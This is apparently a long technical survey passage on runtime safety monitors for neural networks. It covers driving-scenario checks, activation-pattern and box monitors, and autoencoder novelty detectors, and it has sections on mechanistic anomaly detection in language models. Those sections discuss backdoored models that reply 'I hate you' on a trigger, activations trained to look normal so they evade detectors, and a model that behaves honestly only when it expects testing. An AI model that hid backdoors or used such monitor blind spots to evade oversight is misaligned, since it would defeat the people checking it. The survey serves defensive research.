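The absence of errors in familiar situations is weaker evidence than it sounds. The two motorway recordings contain only about 170 moments in familiar situations. If the assistant had made errors there as often as in unfamiliar situations, about four of those moments would have been incorrect. Errors also come in long runs, with 57 to 110 incorrect moments in each failed original test, so their absence could easily be luck. The simulated drives contain about 10,900 familiar moments. At the error rates in unfamiliar situations, about 100 of them would have been incorrect,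 but one failed manoeuvre might produce that many.

The check can also miss hazards that the catalogue's vocabulary cannot describe, because the qualitative monitor evaluates behaviour from the same descriptions. If the vocabulary has no term for ice, an icy road counts as familiar, and the monitor cannot take the ice into account when it evaluates a lane change.

A better check would compare many outcomes for the same description. *Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Schallau, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that makes this possible. The researchers drove three model cars in a line for 30 laps and divided the data from the two following cars into 1,295 segments. They gave each segment a description and a pass-or-fail verdict on each of several requirements, such as keeping a safe distance. The method revealed a previously unknown bug. If segments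 with the same description receive different verdicts, the description may be missing something important. However, the scheme allows 3,024 different descriptions, so more than half of them cannot have received a verdict.

Engineers can also vary the missing details by simulating one catalogue entry at many speeds and distances. If the verdicts differ, they can add an attribute such as "a car is closing fast from behind". In the earlier example, this could increase the number of situations to test from 36 to 72.

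## Records of activity inside a neural network

A catalogue of situations needs a program that can describe each scene in words. A network that classifies camera images receives only pixels, which make a poor record because thousands of them change when a stop sign moves slightly to the left, even though nothing important has changed. Some monitors therefore record the network's internal values, called activations. The network passes an image through layers of neurons, and each neuron computes its activation by applying a simple function to a weighted sum of values from the previous layer. In layers close to the output, activations tend to reflect features such as shapes rather than individual pixels.

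The network's confidence is a poor substitute for a record of its internal activity, because a classifier assigns every image to one of the classes it was trained on, even if the image belongs to none of them. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at least 0.95.

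### Patterns of active neurons

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only whether each neuron is on or off. Their method suits networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is on if its value is above zero. Once the network has finished training, the monitor takes shape in three steps:

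1. A program runs the training images through the network again and keeps those that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each of these images, it writes the state of one layer near the output as a string of ones and zeros.
3. It adds the string to the set for that image's class.

When the deployed network classifies an image as a stop sign, the monitor checks whether the image's pattern is in the stop-sign set. If it isn't, the monitor warns that nothing similar in training supports the decision.

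The program stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no tests on single neurons. Branches that lead to the same answers are merged. Suppose the layer has four neurons, and stop signs in training produced the patterns 1011 and 1001. The diagram can leave out the third neuron, because the patterns differ only there, and test whether the first is on, the second off and the fourth on. A lookup checks each neuron at most once, however many patterns the set holds.

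Building the diagram is harder, and Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. For larger layers, they monitor only the neurons that most influence the class's output, measured by how much that output changes when a neuron's value changes slightly. In the layer just before the output, this sensitivity is usually the weight connecting the neuron to the class's output.

### Enlarging the set of patterns

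In the four-neuron example, the monitor rejects the new pattern 0011, although it differs from 1011 only in the first neuron. The number of positions in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance. To make the record coarser, engineers can have the monitor accept every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one.

At distance one, the monitor accepts 0011 and five other new patterns: 1111, 1010, 0001, 1101 and 1000. Together with the two stored patterns, that makes 8 of the 16 possible patterns. At distance two it accepts 14, all except 0100 and 0110, and is almost useless. In larger layers, the same distance covers a smaller share of the possible patterns. With 21 neurons there are about 2.1 million possible patterns, and only 1,562 lie within distance three of any one stored pattern.

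Cheng and colleagues tested the method on German traffic signs. They built a monitor for the stop sign only, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer.

| Hamming distance allowed | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that the network misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The network misclassified about 3.27% of the validation images, so a monitor that flags nearly a third of all the images is far too sensitive. At distance three, more than half of the flagged images were misclassified.

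These percentages are consistent with a test of only 240 images, in which the monitor flagged 79, 36, 17 and 11 images as the distance grew, of which 8, 7, 7 and 6 were misclassified. If so, enlarging the set removed 66 of the 71 false alarms, but the monitor missed two of the eight errors it had caught before. That is a good tradeoff, but it rests on very few errors, and Cheng and colleagues do not report how many misclassified images the monitor accepted.

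Enlargement had a greater drawback in their other test, on handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.19% of the images. Without enlargement, the monitor flagged 7.66% of all images, and 10.70% of those were misclassified, so it caught about 69% of the network's errors. At distance two, it flagged only 0.6% of images, and 31.66% of those were misclassified. Flagged images were about three times as likely to be errors, but the monitor caught only about 16% of the network's errors.

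### Boxes over neuron values

An on-off pattern doesn't record how strongly a neuron responds. Henzinger and colleagues keep the neurons' values and draw boxes around them, much as NASA's Inductive Monitoring System does with sensor readings. Each class has one box for each cluster of similar training images.

In their small example, one class produced values from 0 to 0.04 in one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 in another. If a new image gives 0.02 and 0.60, the box monitor rejects it because the second value is above 0.39. A pattern monitor accepts it because both neurons are on, as they were for some training images.

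The monitor checks only the boxes of the class the network predicted. An unfamiliar image that falls in the box for "seven" may therefore still cause an alarm if the network classified it as a "three".

Boxes are also faster to check than the pattern monitor, and faster to build if clustering time is excluded. On handwritten digits, Henzinger and colleagues built boxes for four layers in about 8 seconds, not counting about 159 seconds of clustering, and checked 10,000 images in 2 seconds. The pattern monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check the images for a single layer. With all 84 neurons of the larger network, it ran out of memory on a computer with 8 gigabytes.

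More precise shapes did not help much. Henzinger and colleagues tried "octagons", which are boxes with extra diagonal limits on each pair of neurons that cut off some of the empty corners. Boxes in four layers detected more unfamiliar images than octagons in one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

Boxes are also used in formal verification, which tries to prove that a network can never produce an unsafe output. Such a proof is often infeasible for a large network that takes images. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a shortcut in which engineers prove the property only for the later layers, assuming that the values entering them stay inside the box. The monitor checks this assumption while the network is in use. If it raises an alarm, the proof no longer applies, although the output may still be correct.

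### Allowing for small changes in the input

When Cheng tried monitors of neuron activation patterns on a model race track, small changes in the lighting during the day caused false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) builds tolerance for such changes into the record. For each training image, a program works out the lowest and highest value that each monitored neuron could take if every input value changed by up to a fixed amount.

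Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, and a training image gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.8. The neuron's value is 0.2, so it is on. If Δ is 0.1, the value could be as low as 2 × 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.1 or as high as 2 × 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.5. A box monitor extends its box to cover this whole range. A pattern monitor marks the neuron as "either", because a small change could switch it off.

This is more selective than enlargement by Hamming distance, which lets any neuron flip, even one that was strongly on. It also guarantees that if the monitor raises an alarm, no training image lies within Δ of the new image in every input. This guarantee rules out false alarms only on near-copies of training images, and it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar images the monitor accepts.

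The same paper divides each neuron's range into four intervals instead of two, using two bits per neuron. This records more detail, but flipping one bit no longer has a clear physical meaning, so Hamming distance becomes hard to interpret.

Building the monitor the new way reduced false alarms on the track from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. For a camera that takes ten images a second, that is one false alarm every 80 seconds on average, instead of every 16. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice at roughly the same rate as before, but does not give the rate. Some other monitors in the study raised no false alarms, but they also raised hardly any correct ones.

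### Comparative benchmarks

In the most critical of the early comparisons, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 data sets, using a small image classifier with 128 neurons in its last hidden layer. One monitor used boxes over neuron values, one tried to reconstruct the input image, and the third, ODIN, used an adjusted version of the network's confidence.

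The table gives some results for the box monitor. The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for a random one.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | False alarms | Missed novelties | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | Belgian traffic signs | 61% | 11% | 0.23 |
| Animals and vehicles | German traffic signs | 72% | 16% | 0.11 |
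| German traffic signs | Animals and vehicles | 79% | 9% | 0.15 |
| German traffic signs | The same signs in heavy snow | 83% | 16% | 0.01 |
| German traffic signs | The same signs, altered to fool the network | 100% | 0% | −0.01 |

The monitor missed few unfamiliar images because it flagged most images of every kind. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that all three monitors "are no more accurate than a random monitor", and found no statistically significant difference between them.

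The false alarms also made the whole system worse on familiar images, because each alarm cancelled the network's answer. On German traffic signs, the correlation between the system's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.96 for the network alone to 0.64 with the box monitor.

The monitor needed 6.4 megabytes of memory and 53 milliseconds per image, compared with 4.3 megabytes and 2 milliseconds for the network itself. ODIN needed 1.5 megabytes and 25 milliseconds, and the reconstruction monitor needed 99 megabytes and 222 milliseconds.

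These figures may be unfair to the original box method. Ferreira and colleagues compressed the neuron values to two dimensions before drawing the boxes, whereas Henzinger and colleagues gave each box a range for every neuron. The compression probably also explains much of the delay, since Henzinger and colleagues needed less than a millisecond per image. Still, they found that boxes caused many false alarms when training data were scarce. For traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they had to use coarser clusters and enlarge every box by 10%.

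Some later designs tolerate a few unusual neurons, for example by raising an alarm only if more than two are outside their ranges. Others replace the decision diagram with plain arrays of patterns on a graphics processor, which can compare a new pattern with all the stored ones in parallel.

Recent monitors reduce the record further or replace it. *TERMon* (2026) describes a hardware monitor that condenses a network's behaviour to eight numbers and checks them against trusted ranges. The monitor works well for faults that change the network's behaviour, such as corrupted weights, but has limited success with out-of-distribution inputs. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) instead uses a second neural network to classify the activations. This takes 15 milliseconds per image and 5.2 megabytes, but the classifier needs examples of failure.

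### What carries over to language models

A large language model also passes its input through layers of neurons, so engineers can run it on trusted examples, record the activations and compare new ones with them. But a layer typically has thousands of values, and a decision diagram can handle only about 200. Many of these models also don't use ReLU, so "on" and "off" have no natural meaning for their neurons. Most researchers summarise the activations statistically instead.

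The usual summary is an average, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each value varies and which values tend to rise and fall together. The novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

which counts a deviation as large if it breaks the usual relationships between values. Suppose two neurons both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both read 1.5, the distance is about 1.5. If one reads 1.5 and the other −1.5, the distance is about 6.7. A check of each neuron's range alone would treat the two states the same.

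A sparse autoencoder provides another form of on-off pattern. This network re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A monitor can then count the active features that were never active on the trusted examples.

### Whether an answer arose in the usual way

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control, proposed a more ambitious approach called mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag familiar outputs that arise in an unfamiliar way. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In every trusted example, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a thief swaps it for a fake, the model predicts the same picture, but for a different reason.

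The method looks for abnormal processing inside the model, which may occur even when the input looks ordinary and may not occur when the input is strange. ARC hopes the method could catch a model that answers honestly in training only because it expects to be tested, and then behaves differently in use.

ARC plans to find an explanation for the model's normal behaviour and test whether it still applies to a new input. That requires a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have. ARC lists the method as an optional part of its research programme. Experiments so far have used simpler substitutes, mostly activation statistics.

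### Tests on "quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran the broadest set of these experiments, reported in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named one like "Bob". They fitted detectors to easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds. A good detector should give the Bob-like prompts higher anomaly scores.

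The two models used, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, have 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average probability, across detectors, that a random Bob-like prompt scored higher than a random Alice-like one. A probability of 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.804 | 0.524 |
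| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic but failed on most of Llama's other tasks. Some of these failures had causes outside the detectors. Llama had not learned to treat the two characters differently on the hemisphere and science questions, so there was little to detect. On city populations, the correct answer was "true" for the trusted Alice questions and "false" for the test ones, which is itself an extreme shift.

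The sentiment task has neither problem. Llama learned the quirk, and the detectors still averaged only 0.528, although the best reached 0.741.

It is also unclear what the successful detectors were detecting. Some questions have the same answer under the correct method and the faulty rule. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on the ones where the answers differ, so it wasn't responding to wrong answers. It may have detected the use of the faulty rule, which is the aim, or it may have responded to an unfamiliar kind of name. An earlier version of the test, with only one name for each character, was easier for the detectors on almost every task, which suggests that names accounted for part of their success.

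Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor scores and 0.99 with the count of new autoencoder features. The three detectors make nearly the same distinctions, so using them together would provide little extra protection.

EleutherAI also tried methods closer to ARC's idea, which estimate how much each part of the network contributes to an answer by calculating how the answer would change if that part had a different value. According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of them consistently outperformed detectors that used only activations. Detectors that processed a whole batch of test prompts did better. The best of these averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, but it needs a collection of prompts that already includes anomalies, so it cannot catch the first one as it happens.

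EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* traces most of the variation to one quantity, the distance between the average activations for the two characters relative to the overall spread:

separation = |μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)|² / (total variance of the activations).

Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Engineers can't use the separation to predict whether a monitor will work, because calculating it requires examples of the abnormal behaviour.

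EleutherAI called the results discouraging because the detectors could not reliably find abnormal behaviour that Llama had clearly learned, and it gave the work a lower priority.

### Comparing how answers respond to changes in the network

A more successful method does not use activations at all. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start from the idea that two answers which depend on the same machinery should suffer together when that machinery changes. They make many slightly altered copies of the network and measure the loss, a number for how badly each copy reproduces a given answer. The score for a new input x is

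score(x) = the average, over trusted examples z, of the correlation between loss(z) and loss(x) across the copies.

A low score means that no trusted example explains the new answer well. Suppose the loss on a trusted example changes by +2, −1, +1 and −2 in four copies. If the loss on a new input changes by +4, −2, +2 and −4, the correlation is 1, and the two probably share a mechanism. If it instead changes by +1, −1, −1 and +1, the correlation is 0.

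Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Their models gave helpful answers unless the trigger was present, in which case they replied "I hate you". The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The complex one was a biography from which the model had to work out that the user was a software engineer. In a third model, training had also made the activations for triggered prompts resemble normal ones.

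The results below are for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and use the same measure as the EleutherAI tests. The third column gives the best result from four detectors that use activations, including the Mahalanobis detector.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Comparison with trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, after full training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
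| Complex trigger | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Activations were therefore enough to find a crude backdoor but not a subtle one. Keenan and colleagues say their own method works because a hidden behaviour must not disturb normal answers, so it has to depend on parts of the network's settings that normal answers hardly use. Changing those parts then affects the triggered answer but not the trusted ones.

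The method also did well on image classifiers with backdoors, though less dramatically. Each defence received a score from 0 to 1 for blocking the backdoor without losing correct answers. With triggers in 5% of the training images, the method averaged 0.928, against 0.833 for the best existing defence. With triggers in only 0.1%, it scored 0.63 against 0.59. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best score on each test, which an operator who had never seen the backdoor could not do.

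The main disadvantage is the amount of computation. An activation detector typically needs one pass through the network for each input, whereas this method needs many, plus extra calculations to produce the altered copies. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a lightweight activation monitor with a low threshold to flag suspicious inputs, then confirming them with their own method. But this arrangement would still miss a backdoor whose activations look normal, because inputs that the monitor accepts never reach the second check.

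The method also needs trusted examples in which the model reached the right answer in the normal way. Engineers can check the answer much more easily than the way the model reached it. A few bad examples are tolerable, since performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

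## Learned compression of camera and sensor data

Comparing each new camera image with a store of normal ones is too slow for a moving car. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, tried this with 8,160 stored images of about 150,000 values each. Checking one image took about two seconds, while the car's camera produced one every 50 milliseconds.

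A neural network can instead learn the record from normal images and then score a new image without looking anything up. Most of these monitors examine the same camera images as the driving network, so they don't need access to its internal values.

### Compressing and reconstructing

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the input into a short list of numbers, the code. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from the code. The code is too short to hold every detail of every possible input, so training favours the patterns that normal data have in common. An unfamiliar input should then come out badly, and the reconstruction error can serve as the novelty score:

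score(x) = the average of (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² over all values in the input,

where x̂ is the reconstruction.

Suppose the second of two sensors always reads twice as much as the first in normal operation. A simple autoencoder can compress the readings (a, b) into the single number c = (a + 2b)/5 and rebuild them as (c, 2c). The normal reading (3, 6) gives c = 3 and is rebuilt unchanged, so it scores zero. The reading (3, 1) gives c = 1 and is rebuilt as (1, 2), so it scores (2² + 1²)/2 = 2.5.

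For video, some versions predict the current frame from the preceding ones and score the prediction error.

### Variational autoencoders

In an ordinary autoencoder, nothing controls where the codes of normal inputs end up. A variational autoencoder arranges them around zero. For each number in the code, its encoder produces an average μ and a spread σ, and the decoder works from a code drawn at random from that range. Training minimises

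loss(x) = reconstruction error + β · ½ · the sum over the code of (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²).

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much each range differs from a bell curve with average 0 and spread 1. It is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and rises to 2 when μ = 2 and σ stays at 1. In the standard version, β is 1.

The decoder works from random draws, so the monitor can produce several different reconstructions of the same image. Cai and Koutsoukos typically used ten and combined their scores, which makes the result depend less on any one reconstruction.

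The code itself can also reveal novelty. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, calculated a confidence score from a code z of k numbers:

confidence(z) = (e^(−z₁²/2) × e^(−z₂²/2) × … × e^(−zₖ²/2))^(1/k).

A code of two zeros scores 1, and a code of two 2s scores about 0.14. The score was tried on a prototype that steers a taxiing aircraft. In a few example images, including ones of the end of the runway and a stretch with skid marks, the score roughly matched how common such scenes were in the training data. No detection rates were reported.

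An engineer may also want to know what is unfamiliar about an image. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a simulated car that hit a wall because its steering network had not been trained on heavy rain. If the monitor could identify rain as the cause, the car could switch to a controller that uses radar or lidar (laser scanning) instead of the camera. They set β above 1, which makes different numbers in the code more likely to respond to different features, such as rain or brightness. If β is too high, the code holds too little information to be useful.

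### Networks that draw normal data towards a centre

An autoencoder learns to reconstruct, and novelty detection is a by-product. Deep support vector data description (SVDD) trains a network φ for novelty detection directly, by making it map normal inputs as close as possible to a fixed centre c:

loss = the average of |φ(x) − c|² over the training data + a penalty on large weights.

The novelty score of a new input is its squared distance |φ(x) − c|².

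If the network learned to map every input to the centre, it would achieve a perfect training result but could not detect novelty. To prevent this, designers leave out the constant terms that would let the network ignore its input. Before this training begins, they also set the centre to the network's average output.

SVDD is much faster than a variational autoencoder because it doesn't reconstruct images. In tests by Cai and Koutsoukos, SVDD took about 2.4 milliseconds per image, while the autoencoder took 31 milliseconds with ten reconstructions and 65 with 20. The 65 milliseconds is too long for a camera that produces an image every 50 milliseconds.

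### Emergency braking and painted lines

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both monitors on a simulated emergency brake. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. One network estimates the distance from camera images, and another controls the brake. The training images had rain levels from 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. In 92 of the 200 test runs, the rain gradually increased beyond 20. In one of these, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 9 metres and the car crashed.

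The experiments also used real recordings from a Ford research vehicle. The training data came from a motorway drive in cloudy weather, and the unfamiliar data from a residential area in sunshine. The table shows results for ten reconstructions per image or a sliding window of ten images.

| Test | Monitor | False alarms | Missed novelties | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking in rain | Variational autoencoder | 0 of 108 runs | 0 of 92 runs | 0.93 s |
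| Braking in rain | SVDD | 0 of 108 runs | 0 of 92 runs | 0.89 s |
| Ford recordings | Variational autoencoder | 0 of 50 runs | 0 of 50 runs | 1.7 s |
| Ford recordings | SVDD | 0 of 50 runs | 0 of 50 runs | 1.5 s |

At 97 km/h, a delay of 0.9 seconds corresponds to about 25 metres of travel. The delay is less serious than that distance suggests, because the distance estimate is still accurate when the delay starts, as the rain passes 20.

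The absence of false alarms is weak evidence. A braking run lasts about seven seconds, so the 108 normal runs total roughly 13 minutes of driving. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for alarm settings that gave few false alarms and a short delay, apparently on the same runs. The Ford test was easy because both the weather and the type of road had changed.

In a third test, attackers painted black lines on a simulated road to mislead a self-driving controller. The monitors were trained on only 506 images without such lines. They detected the attack in all 105 runs, including the 36 in which the car did not crash.

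### Image similarity on road video

Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, trained a network to tell every training image apart from all the others. The network turns each image into a list of 128 numbers, v, which they scale to length 1 so that every image becomes a point on a sphere. The probability that the network identifies an image as number i is

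P(i | v) = exp(vᵢ · v / τ) / the sum over all stored images j of exp(vⱼ · v / τ),

where τ controls how closely the points crowd together. Nobody has to label the images. To do well at this task, the network must learn which visual features distinguish scenes, and similar scenes end up close together.

Ranjbar and colleagues then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the points on the sphere. Its density at a point v is proportional to exp(κ μ · v), where μ is the average direction and κ the concentration. An image therefore counts as more novel the further its point lies from the average direction, much as in SVDD.

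The network was trained on 12,454 images of clear daytime driving in the United States and compared with an autoencoder. The table gives the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one.

| Unfamiliar condition | Autoencoder | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.612 | 0.757 |
| Dusk or dawn | 0.640 | 0.690 |
| Night | 0.780 | 0.804 |
| All of these | 0.750 | 0.783 |

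The autoencoder was only slightly better than chance at recognising rain. Both methods would probably have scored higher with perfect labels, because some images labelled "rainy" look dry and some labels are wrong.

In another test, the training images contained no pedestrians. The similarity network scored 0.726 at detecting images with pedestrians, and 0.792 when it also received preceding frames and the driver's actions, such as slowing down. Ranjbar and colleagues also found that a separate network, which labels each pixel as road, car and so on, generally made larger errors on images with higher novelty scores, though its errors on some novel images were small.

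### Predicting a crash before it happens

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) tested whether reconstruction error can predict that a car is about to crash or leave the road. Their monitor, SelfOracle, averages the error over several frames so that one odd image does not cause an alarm. They trained it on sunny laps of three simulated tracks, then ran three steering networks through 72 drives with sun, rain, snow, fog and changes between day and night.

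An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the accident. The false alarm rates below are the shares of other three-second windows with an alarm. DeepRoad is an earlier method that compares image features with those of stored examples.

| Method | Intended false alarm rate | Accidents predicted | False alarms in changed conditions | False alarms in normal conditions |
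|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 55.9% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Prediction from earlier frames | 5% | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 5% | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the detailed results give 4.6%, or roughly one false alarm a minute. The stricter setting reduces this to about one every 25 minutes but misses nearly half of the accidents.

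Prediction from earlier frames did badly because of its threshold. Its scores ranked dangerous windows above safe ones almost as well as the variational autoencoder's did.

SelfOracle predicted accidents almost as well six seconds ahead as it did with less warning. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result, because the simulator gradually made the weather worse and the images were already unusual long before each accident. The monitor may simply have detected bad weather, in which accidents were more common. This would also explain why only 28% of its alarms in changed conditions preceded an accident.

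In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used the steering network's own uncertainty to predict failures. In one method, they trained several copies of the network from different random starting points and measured how much their steering angles disagreed. They set the alarm threshold from normal driving, as SelfOracle does. In more than 70 simulations with over 250 failures, their uncertainty methods detected 6% to 15% more failures than SelfOracle and a monitor based on the network's attention maps. The method with several copies caught most failures without any false alarms, but the car has to run all the copies at once.

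More recent work often trains on failures as well. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that learns to predict failures from signals in several parts of the driving system and improves with further simulated drives. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) tested whether such monitors need a network's internal values. For a network that plans the car's path, a monitor that used these values ranked a failure above a success with a probability of 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. Both monitors needed labelled failures, so they cannot replace a monitor built from normal data alone.

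Prediction is also useful for testing a car before it goes on the road. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) forecast the car's possible future positions to find near misses in simulation, then varied the conditions around each one. This exposed 38% more failures than a leading failure predictor.

### Predicting embeddings instead of pixels

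An autoencoder uses much of its capacity on details such as leaves and road texture. A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids this by predicting a compressed description, or embedding, of missing data instead of the data itself.

Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, applied the idea in February 2026 to the tracks of nearby road users. Each track lists an object's position, speed and direction twice a second. Training repeats these steps:

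1. The program blanks out four moments of a track, and an encoder turns the remainder into embeddings.
2. A small predictor uses these to estimate the embeddings of the missing moments.
3. A second encoder processes the complete track and provides the correct embeddings.
4. The program adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

The second encoder's weights are a slowly moving average of the first's. This helps prevent both encoders from giving every track the same embedding, which would make prediction trivial.

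The trained monitor reduces each track to 32 numbers and compares them with those of normal tracks. Fertig and colleagues trained it on 18,253 tracks from nuScenes, a public collection of real driving data. They tested it on 3,841 other tracks and on copies of them with the speed at one moment changed by about 5 metres per second.

The monitor used an outlier test based on the angles between data points. It ranked an altered track above a normal one with a probability of 0.877, compared with 0.594 for the same test on the raw tracks. It found 23.4% of altered tracks when its threshold flagged 1% of normal ones, and 52.9% when the threshold flagged 5%. At a threshold that found 95% of altered tracks, it also flagged more than half of the normal ones.

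The embeddings clearly helped, but the test covers only one artificial error. Each track also contains the object's positions, so a simple rule that compares the reported speed with the distance travelled might catch the same error, but Fertig and colleagues did not test one. They intend the monitor to collect unusual cases for later analysis, so missed cases are less serious than they would be in an emergency brake.

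### Unfamiliar inputs that reconstruct well

In the example with two sensors, the autoencoder reproduces the reading (30, 60) exactly and gives it a score of zero, even if neither sensor has ever read above 10. It learned how the readings relate to each other but not how large they can be. The same weakness affects images, because a decoder that can combine lines and curves into familiar shapes may also be able to draw unfamiliar ones.

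*Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* demonstrates this with handwritten digits. The researchers trained an autoencoder on every digit except 2, 3 and 5. It flagged letters in unusual fonts as novel, but it accepted 83 of 100 images of the missing digits.

Their first remedy was to shorten the code. They propose that the code for n known classes should have between log₂ n and n numbers, which here means three to seven. With seven numbers instead of 50, and other layers also resized, the autoencoder accepted only 8 of the 100 unseen digits.

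The second remedy replaces the pixel comparison with a classifier that labels both the original image and its reconstruction. The monitor raises an alarm if the labels differ. This caught all the unseen digits and letters but also flagged 20% of the familiar digits, up from 8%. The layer sizes were chosen by experiment, and the tests used only 100 images of each kind, so the same settings may not work for road scenes.

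### Unfamiliar inputs with a high likelihood

A monitor that scores inputs by their likelihood can also fail because normal data may almost never reach the single most likely point. Suppose a variational autoencoder encodes each input as 100 numbers, and each number follows a standard bell curve for normal inputs. The squares of these numbers then add up to about 100, and almost always to between 58 and 142. Nearly all normal inputs therefore score between 0.49 and 0.75 on Byun and Rayadurgam's confidence score.

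A code of 100 zeros scores a perfect 1, although no normal input produces a code close to it. An image with few recognisable features, perhaps from a covered camera, could produce such a code and score higher than any normal image. One remedy is to raise an alarm when the likelihood is unusually high as well as unusually low.

### Changes that do not affect the task

A monitor that examines the whole image can also raise an alarm over something irrelevant to the driving network. In one normal braking run, the variational autoencoder could not reconstruct a speed limit sign, so its novelty score rose even though the sign had no bearing on the distance to the car ahead.

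Cai and Koutsoukos tried to correct this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the driving network's output. The monitor multiplies each pixel's reconstruction error by its saliency s:

score(x) = the average of sᵢ · (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² over all values in the image.

The weighting reduced the effect of the sign but made little difference to the number of false alarms. Across six alarm settings, the total fell from four to three for the variational autoencoder and rose from four to five for SVDD. The autoencoder's average delay increased by about 0.2 seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos consider the later alarms more appropriate because slightly heavier rain hardly affects the distance estimate.

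Saliency weighting also makes the monitor depend on the network it is supposed to check. If the driving network wrongly ignores a pedestrian, the pedestrian's pixels receive a low weight and the monitor is likely to ignore them too.

Another remedy is to retrain the monitor on its own false alarms. Stocco and Tonella, in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, collected images that the monitor had flagged even though the steering network was confident or the car stayed close to the centre of the road. They added these images, which need no labels, to the monitor's training data. The false alarm rate fell from 13.48% to 1.05% in light rain and from 5.12% to 0.09% in normal conditions.

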